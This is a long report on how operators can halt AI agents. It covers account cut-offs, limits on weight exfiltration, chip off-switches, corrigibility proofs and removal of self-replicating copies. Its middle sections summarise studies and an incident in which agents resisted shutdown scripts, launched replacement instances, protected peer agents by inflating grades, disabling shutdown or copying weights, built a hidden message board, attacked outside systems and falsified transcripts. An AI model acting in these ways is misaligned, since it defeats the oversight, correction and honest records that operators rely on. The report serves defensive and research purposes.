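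The cut-off prevents new decisions, but it doesn't stop payments already scheduled at the bank. A script that the agent left running in its sandbox can also keep sending requests, so the company still needs to block them at the payment gateway. Some harnesses switch to a backup provider when the first returns an error, so the company has to revoke the backup provider's key too.

If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can unload the weights, disconnect the servers or switch them off. This stops every agent on those servers. NVIDIA's agent safety platform offers a more selective control. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

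Anyone can download an open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model once its developer has released it. A company can stop an agent on its own servers, but someone with a leaked checkpoint of that agent can download the same weights and resume it.

| Where the model runs | What a cut-off stops | Level of halting |
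|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers | New steps by every copy that uses the account | Effects stopped, once scheduled work and leftover scripts have also ended. Restoration prevented only while no other model can take over. |
| On the company's machines, with private weights | New steps by every copy that uses those machines | The same, provided that no other copy of the weights exists. |
| On the company's machines, with open weights | New steps on those machines | Effects stopped for copies on those machines, under the same condition. Restoration remains possible elsewhere. |

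In all three cases, the checkpoints still exist, so a cut-off never reaches the fourth level, where no copies remain.

### How long it takes to move the weights

Private weights are a useful point of control only while they stay private. Their size helps keep them private, because large files take time to send. A 1 TB file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table compares this file with the 0.8 MB transcript from earlier.

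| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | 0.8 MB transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Less than a millisecond |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 6 milliseconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 64 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6.4 seconds |

LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, reports that loading DeepSeek-R1 typically takes several minutes from a local disk and up to tens of minutes from remote storage. Without a limit on outgoing data, someone could therefore copy a large model before staff could react.

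### Limits on outgoing data

When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has taken over much of its systems. The company also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. These measures are among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for resisting the most capable state attackers.

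A stricter approach limits the total amount of data that may ever leave the servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that if this total is smaller than the weights, an attacker can't send all of them out over the network, even with full control of the servers. Staff would only have to count outgoing data, which is easier than recognising every possible attack.

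However, the servers also have to send out the model's replies, and a trillion tokens of English text take up about 4 TB, four times as much as the weights in the example. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its replies more briefly, then compressed them to about 3 per cent of their original size. At that ratio, the trillion tokens would take up roughly 120 GB, and the total could stay well below 1 TB. But a heavily used model may write far more than a trillion tokens.

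Redwood Research estimated about a 25 per cent chance that such a cap could cheaply prevent theft over the network, and about a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. It also warned that an intruder could run the model unmonitored inside the data centre, without moving the weights. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an unauthorised copy of an agent from running there either.

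### Compression and slow leaks

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could compress weights to make them 16 to 100 times smaller, which would reduce the time for a theft from months to days. These factors apply to weights stored at 16 bits per parameter, while the 1 TB example assumes 8. The example file would therefore become 8 to 50 times smaller, shrinking to between 125 GB and 20 GB.

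Faster transfers leave less time for detection. If staff have a one per cent chance each day of noticing a transfer at 1 megabit a second, the chances are:

| Size of the weights | Time to send them | Chance that staff notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 93 days | 61 per cent |
| 125 GB | 12 days | 11 per cent |
| 20 GB | 2 days | 2 per cent |

The evidence for the smallest compressed size is weak. Brown and colleagues got their best results with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They spent less effort restoring the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per parameter. For the greatest compression, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not fully test the model. Even so, an operator shouldn't base a shutdown guarantee on the uncompressed size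 of the weights.

Brown and colleagues also tested defences. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress made a difference of only 3 to 10 per cent. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was in use took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, although the researchers did not test deliberate removal. Such a watermark can help investigators trace a leak, but it can't stop a stolen model.

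An attacker who controls the servers might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A model's reply depends on the prompt, the weights and a random seed, so a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and compare the results. Small differences between computers still cause some variation, which leaves a little room for hidden data. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information sent.

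For a 1 TB model whose servers send out about 1 TB a day, that would lengthen the leak from one day to more than 200 days. By then, staff may have found the leak or the model may be out of date. But if the attacker could also compress the weights by a factor of 8 to 50, as in the example above, the leak would take about 4 to 25 days.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that outsiders can learn about a model's weights or structure from its answers to many queries, without breaking into the servers. They may also be able to train an imitation of the model on those answers. If these threats prove realistic, developers would need to detect such attempts and limit how fast each user can send queries.

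### Why a limit cannot hold back the transcript

The limit that delays the weights for 93 days delays the transcript for only 6.4 seconds. To delay the transcript as long, the operator would have to limit all outgoing data to 0.8 bits a second, or one character every ten seconds. No useful service could run at that speed. Compressing the transcript would shorten the delay, and a short note may be enough to continue the task.

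Limits on outgoing data can keep the original model inside the data centre, but not the agent's saved work. Someone outside may be able to continue that work, depending on which other models are available.

### Resuming under another model

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

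Other measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give somewhat different gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. In AISI's tests on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The gap also varies by benchmark. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

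These gaps limit how long a cut-off can prevent restoration. Suppose the invoice agent uses the best closed model available, and the company closes its account today. If the trend continues, someone who kept the checkpoint could probably download an equally capable model within a year. For simpler work there may be no delay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, but says that either kind can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Checking an invoice is well within that range.

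These studies tested models on tasks that the models had started themselves. Researchers do not appear to have directly measured how well one model finishes work that another began. The new model can't use the first model's attention cache, may have a lower limit on transcript length and may expect tool requests in a different format. It could also misread a plan that the first model left incomplete. But most of the work may already be done when the new model takes over.

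An operator could test this by pausing a set of harmless tasks halfway, resuming some with the original model and the rest with another, and comparing the two groups' success rates. Until such results exist, it is safer to assume that changing the model will not stop the agent. The gateway can refuse the agent's payments whichever model the agent uses.

### Chips that run only with permission

If an agent can keep running on a model that anyone can download, the remaining point of control is the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed operating licences for the specialised chips in AI data centres. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each licence periodically, and a security module on the chip would stop it from operating if the licence lapsed.

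Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a more robust version. It places thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each of which controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without. The licence works as follows:

1. **Request.** A block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants licences, probably through the chip's owner.
2. **Issue.** If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number.
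3. **Check.** The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then increases its usage allowance. An old licence won't work, because it contains a different number.
4. **Expiry.** Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so restoring an old state can't bring it back. But the allowance limits operations rather than time, so it could last longer on a chip that runs slowly. An authority that wants to promise shutdown by a deadline would also need a time limit.

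The large number of blocks protects against tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. The blocks store only a public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal.

Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a keep-alive signal that every data-centre chip would have to receive each minute.

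| | Operating licence | Embedded off-switch | Keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | CNAS | Petrie | Nitzberg |
| Location of the check | One security module per chip | Thousands of blocks per chip | Built into the chip |
| Renewal | Periodic | Every few hours or days | Every minute |
| Status | Many of the parts exist, but they need stronger protection | A design on paper | A suggestion in an interview |

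Some on-chip security mechanisms are already in use. According to CNAS, iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and some commercial hardware requires a licence to operate. CNAS (2024) also reports that NVIDIA's AI training chips contain secure cryptographic modules, and that researchers demonstrated in 2023 how an Intel processor's security module could restrict unauthorised use of a model. But most commercial versions aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection.

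Withholding a chip licence to halt one agent also stops every other program that depends on the chip. Like the other cut-offs, it leaves checkpoints and scheduled payments in place. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular models or workloads, which would be more precise.

### Installed chips, misuse and outages

New security blocks do not affect chips that companies have already bought. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. CNAS proposed updating the firmware of some exported chips in the meantime, but this would offer weaker protection. Both proposals focus on data centres, but *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report in which Anthropic's researchers warn that models may be able to copy themselves without access to one.

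Whoever holds the signing key has great power over other people's computers. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Petrie does not specify who these parties should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement.

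If chips need a keep-alive signal every minute, a longer network failure would halt every chip it cut off, including those running hospital systems. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a dangerous agent could then also keep running for days after the authority's last approval. A fault in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work.

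The licensing system would have to be large. Petrie's example of a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day, requires two billion licences daily, or about 23,000 a second. One chip's requests send out roughly 10 KB of data, which may worry the owners of data centres with no outside connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other unsolved problems, including protection against state attackers, the privacy of chip owners and the variety of chip designs.

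A kill switch is useful only if someone is willing to use it. Nitzberg points out that people might have to decide whether to use it before they have all the information. Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where it is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in September 2026.

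## How agents have behaved when shutdown threatens them or their peers

A fence at the payment gateway works without the invoice agent's cooperation, but a stop message works only if the agent obeys it, and a shutdown that one agent carries out on another depends on the first agent's cooperation. An operator who relies on either a stop message or another agent needs to know what kind of fault to expect. An agent that acts against a stop might start a replacement, disable the shutdown mechanism or falsify its records. This is closer to a Byzantine fault than to a crash, after which a machine does nothing until someone restarts it.

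### Agents that pass the stop order on

Researchers have tried to define an agent that cooperates with being stopped. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four requirements from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. An agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down as it changes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies the last requirement to anything the agent creates, so sub-agents and successors must also respect shutdown commands. If the invoice agent starts a helper to contact suppliers, an order that stops the agent should also stop the helper.

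Nayebi describes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible changes.
5. Do the task.

The weights of the goals, *α*₁ to *α*₅, are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher goal. Any agent that this one creates inherits the same goals. Nayebi proves that over *T* rounds, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

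*ε* × *C* × (1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + … + 1/*γ*ᵀ⁻¹).

Here *ε* measures errors in the agent's learned goals and its planning, and *C* depends mainly on the gaps between the weights. The discount factor *γ* is the value the agent places on a reward next round, as a fraction of the same reward this round.

With no errors, the probability is zero. With any errors, the theorem is useful only for very short runs, because its conditions require a small *γ*. One of the safety margins is always less than *α*₄ but must exceed 2(*α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + *α*₄ + *Bα*₅)*γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *B* is the largest possible task reward. Since *α*₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, this expression is more than 8*α*₄*γ*/(1 − *γ*), so *γ* must be below 1/9. If *γ* is 0.1, the sum in the formula is 1 for one round, 11,111 for five rounds and over a billion for ten, and an agent that works for hours takes far more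 than ten steps.

The proof also assumes that the software copies the five goals into every new agent. It therefore doesn't cover a task that the invoice agent hands to a supplier's agent, or a checkpoint that someone loads into another model.

Someone could also tamper with an agent and overwrite its goals. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that breaks a rule if *P* finishes and otherwise does nothing. A checker that was always right about such agents could tell whether any given *P* finishes, which is the halting problem, and no program can solve it for every *P*. According to Nayebi, a check limited to a fixed number of steps is feasible, and developers may still be able to verify particular agents. A payment gateway can refuse each request when it arrives,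 so it doesn't need to predict what an agent will do.

### When a service loses its instances

Developers don't train current models according to the design in Nayebi's proofs, so only tests can show how those models respond. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran 21 model variants on a Kubernetes cluster, ten times each in two settings. In one setting, the agent was part of a service, and an automated process kept removing the service's instances to free up resources. The researchers recorded whether the agent launched a new instance and whether it set up a separate deployment of at least three instances, which the process would not remove.

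Eighteen of the 21 variants launched a new instance at least once, in a total of 131 of the 210 runs. Seven variants set up a separate deployment, in a total of 25 runs. The table shows some of the results as the number of runs out of ten.

| Model | Launched a new instance | Set up a separate deployment | Created more instances than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
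| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task invited this behaviour. The researchers told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, and that it had to act if the number of instances fell. They did not forbid new deployments, and they counted a run as a complete success only if the agent created one. Nobody ordered the agent to stop. An agent that launched new instances was doing much the same job as a Kubernetes controller.

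*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same task wording and figures for the same 21 variants, so the two publications describe one experiment. Its case studies suggest that some of the excess copying came from confusion. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement, saw that the original deployment was still shrinking, and created a second one that the service did not need. Qwen-2.5-72B kept adding instances to the deployment that the process was shrinking.

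In the other setting, the service was overloaded and the agent had to reduce the load. Zhang and colleagues then tested four models with two modified versions of the instructions. The first banned the agent from using or interfering with the cluster's resources. The second kept this ban and added that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The table shows in how many of ten runs each agent created new instances.

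| Model | Original instructions | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can make it copy itself again despite a ban. But when counting runs with copying, their only evidence is one additional run of o4-mini. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban, but in their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 created instances every time. The stronger finding is that two of the four models largely ignored an explicit ban, although the ban conflicted with the instruction to reduce the load.

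These agents could copy themselves because the researchers had given them direct control of the cluster. When an agent used a commercial model, a new instance contained only the agent's software and settings, while the model stayed on its provider's servers. An agent would need further abilities to copy itself to outside machines. An operator can prevent the copying seen in these tests by not giving the agent permission to create instances.

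### When a script is about to shut the model down

Thorstad describes a more direct test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

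The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task reduced its resistance to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is weak evidence that future models will resist when the result would be catastrophic. The study used one task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and once the instructions mentioned shutdown, resistance was largely limited to one model. The more immediate lesson for operators is that the wording of a stop order can matter a great deal.

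As with lost messages, small failure rates add up. If each of a hundred copies independently has a 2 per cent chance of resisting, all of them will comply only about 13 per cent of the time. Their independence is doubtful, because copies of one model with the same instructions may well behave alike. Repeating an order may not help if a model has disregarded it, though it usually does if the message was lost.

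### When the order threatens another agent

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect other models. They gave eight models tasks at a fictional company, such as grading another agent's work or managing the server that held that agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent, called its peer, would be shut down or deleted. The instructions described how the two had worked together in the past but did not ask the model to protect its peer.

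All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved differently when they believed nobody was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials where it had worked well with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical. Models also protected uncooperative peers, but less often.

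Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it had a peer and in 1 per cent when it did not. Testing an agent alone could therefore underestimate how often the same model resists shutdown in a group.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments with five of the models. In most scenarios, models again protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but the rates did not always match the original figures. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of them, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model behind the service. A figure such as 99.7 per cent may therefore apply only to one model at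 one time.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI peer. This result is evidence against the idea that models are specifically loyal to other AI systems.

Among five Qwen3.5 models, the smaller ones tended to protect peers more often, although the rate did not fall steadily with size. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

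Suppose the company has an auditing agent that grades the invoice agent's work and shuts that agent down if the score is too low. These results suggest that the auditor might raise the score to prevent the shutdown. The company can still use the auditor to find errors, but an ordinary program should compare the payments with the bank's records and trigger the shutdown.

### Self-preservation, the task or unclear instructions

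Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. If unclear instructions cause the resistance, a clear order should end it. If the model is trying to finish its task, it should resist only when a shutdown would keep it from finishing. If it values its own survival, it may resist even a clear order when it has no work left to do.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the environment with the shutdown script. The model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and its resistance disappeared once the instructions stated that shutdown had priority. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, and separately by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. The second result is hard to reconcile with a strong survival motive, because being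 told they would be replaced gave the models no reason to expect to continue.

Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs even when instructed to accept the interruption, so unclear instructions don't fully explain its behaviour. A model that resisted only to finish its task would still be a concern, because operators usually stop agents in the middle of a task and the same motive could arise with almost any work. The shutdown-script tests gave models their goals through instructions, which other instructions could override. A goal learned in training might be harder to override. Researchers could test this by training a model to pursue a goal and then clearly ordering it to shut down.

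Other studies suggest that resistance depends heavily on the prompt. Elstner summarises a 2026 study in which agents had opportunities to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals by scheming. With ordinary prompts, the rate of scheming was close to zero, and the highest rate was 3 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agents to act independently and pursue goals could produce high rates, but prompt text from real agent products rarely did. Kahn describes similar findings that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, possibly from the same study. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, although some scheming remained without one.

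The testing method can also raise the measured rates of misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that automated auditors, models that test other models, often nudge an agent towards misbehaviour. One widely used auditor sometimes writes the start of the agent's misaligned reasoning itself. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

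The assigned task is a weaker explanation for the experiments with peers, because a model that wanted to complete it would have graded its peer honestly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the assigned goal. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the replication, a classifier found that Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for acting anyway in 99 per cent of its misaligned transcripts. Fortune (2026) reports that Song's team suggested one possible explanation, a general aversion to harming other agents. The similar results for human employees fit that suggestion, but neither study identified the cause.

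How a developer might fix a model that acts against a shutdown depends on why it does so. A clearer order may be enough if the model misunderstands, but not if it understands the order and objects to it. An operator setting a shutdown guarantee doesn't need to know the cause. Some models have acted against a shutdown in tests, so the guarantee should hold even if the agent does not cooperate.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

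In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents communicated through a shared software repository and attacked real systems. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another in the repository. |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gain administrator access to the repository and keep using it. |
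| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but they decide not to stop it. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the repository offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI closes the routes it knows about and restricts what agents can request. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board in the repository. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
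| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and begins to contain it. |

Agents were communicating again three days after OpenAI took the repository offline, and one day after the evaluations resumed. *Airlock* gives the interval as two days and describes the repository as wiped, but OpenAI says engineers preserved its storage. The new board did not depend on the old notes, because agents exchanged messages through a different feature of the repository.

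METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the same figures as *Airlock* for the message board and the attack. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The figures are approximate because METR did not have all the messages and used AI agents for much of its analysis. METR's dates broadly match OpenAI's, although its report gives both 7 and 8 July for the start of the evaluation runs.

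The new agents still shared a repository, which gave them a way to communicate. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the internal model behind much of the activity while the earlier board existed. The model may have learned then to look for other agents there. If so, the habit was stored in the model's weights, and clearing the repository or starting new agents would not have removed it.

The board also let one agent continue another's work. About ten hours after the first agent set up the board, a second agent with the same task found it and received a file of the first agent's research. The second agent became the first's successor and assigned work to many others. Killing the first agent after this handover would not have ended the project, so an operator has to treat any store that several agents can write to as part of each agent's saved state.

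This differed from the copying in the Kubernetes tests because OpenAI's evaluation launched the agents, and they passed on information and tasks through the board without having to copy themselves. A limit on creating new instances would not have prevented them from using the board this way.

OpenAI did not detect the agents' activity until after the attack and so had not ordered them to stop, which means the incident also does not show whether agents resist a stop order. Activity declined after many runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why they ended. The agents mainly aimed to get passing scores on their tasks, some of which were impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

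The agents did interfere with the evidence an operator would use to check on them. They looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read those transcripts. METR found false records of commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. During the earlier compromise in June, an agent also created a persistent user account in the repository. This interference is a further reason to rely on records the agent cannot edit, and the company should also check for accounts the agent created.

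## Removing copies from machines the operator does not control

If someone loads the invoice agent's leaked checkpoint onto a rented server, or the agent installs a copy there itself, the company can't switch that server off. The company's gateway can still refuse the copy's payments, but to stop the copy, the company has to find the machine and get its owner to act. How hard this is depends on how easily agents can establish themselves on outside machines and how fast defenders can remove them.

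### How well agents can copy themselves to outside machines

In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an agent would need to spread across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it in place. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

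The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep access to it. Outside a test, an agent would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. Even with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

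AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. The test tasks were simplified, and AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a test in which an agent had to break into another machine on a test network, install model weights and its own software there, and start a working copy, all in one continuous sequence. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind.

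| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | About 5 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6 to 19 per cent |

Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a family of open-weight models. A successful run with Claude therefore left a Qwen agent on the new machine, with Qwen's abilities. Palisade Research found that a copy could then copy itself to another machine, but a chain that began with Claude would not keep Claude's success rate.

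The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the test measured ability rather than inclination, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out. The target machines were also deliberately vulnerable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about agents spreading on their own. The results suggest that installing a copy, one of the stages where agents were weak in 2025, has become much easier on poorly defended machines. They provide little evidence about whether a copy could stay on a machine whose owner was trying to remove it.

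According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They could act that quickly because the activity came from AISI's own systems.

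### The race between copying and removal

The birth-death process, a simple population model, describes copies spreading while defenders remove them. Each copy produces new copies at an average rate *λ*, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate *μ*. The model assumes that both rates stay constant and that each copy spreads and is removed independently of the others.

Let *q* be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event for that copy is a removal with probability *μ*/(*λ* + *μ*), which ends the line. Otherwise the copy reproduces, and then two separate lines have to disappear, which has probability *q*². Therefore

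*q* = *μ*/(*λ* + *μ*) + *q*² × *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*).

The equation has two solutions, 1 and *μ*/*λ*, and the smaller one is the chance of extinction. If *μ* is at least *λ*, removal eventually succeeds with certainty. If *μ* is less than *λ*, the chance of removing all descendants of *n* copies is

(*μ*/*λ*)ⁿ.

Suppose defenders remove copies at 0.8 times the rate at which the copies reproduce. If they start when there is one copy, they have an 80 per cent chance of eventually removing it and all its descendants. The chance of removing every copy falls to 33 per cent if they start at five copies, 11 per cent at ten, and about 1 per cent at twenty. Defenders who can't keep up with the spread may therefore still succeed if they start while there are only a few copies.

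Removal can also take a very long time, even when it is certain to happen eventually. The table is for a case that starts with twenty copies, each making an average of one new copy a week.

| Removals per copy per week | Average life of a copy | Chance that all copies eventually disappear | Time until that chance reaches 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.75 days | 1 per cent | Never |
| 1 | 7 days | 100 per cent | 38 years |
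| 1.25 | 5.6 days | 100 per cent | 24 weeks |
| 2 | 3.5 days | 100 per cent | 7 weeks |

Small changes in speed matter most when defenders remove copies about as fast as the agent makes new ones. If defenders find and remove each copy after an average of 5.6 days instead of 8.75, an effort that had almost no chance of succeeding should finish within six months.

Defenders can also use the model to turn a test result into a removal target. Suppose each attempt to spread succeeds with probability *s*, and defenders trace and remove the copy responsible with probability *d*. Removal keeps up with spread only if *d* is at least *s*. Against an agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time, defenders would need at least an 81 per cent chance of removing the copy behind each attempt. If better-protected machines cut the success rate to 5 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of removal would be enough. Securing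 likely targets therefore makes removal easier even when some attempts still succeed.

### Dormant copies

Dormant copies, such as checkpoints on forgotten disks, don't reproduce but are hard to find. The model can include them by counting the average number of running copies that each running copy leads to during its life. Without dormant copies, this number is *λ*/*μ*, and removal is certain only if it is at most 1.

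Suppose defenders remove running copies faster than those copies reproduce directly, with *λ*/*μ* at 0.8. Each running copy also leaves behind one checkpoint, and a quarter of these checkpoints start running again before anyone deletes them. Each running copy then leads, on average, to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 others, so the population can survive indefinitely.

Even if the total stays below 1, defenders have to wait for dormant copies to restart. A month without activity may mean that every copy is gone, or that the remaining ones are due to restart next month. If the defenders disband their team before then, *μ* will be much lower when the copies restart.

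### Shared weaknesses and shared blind spots

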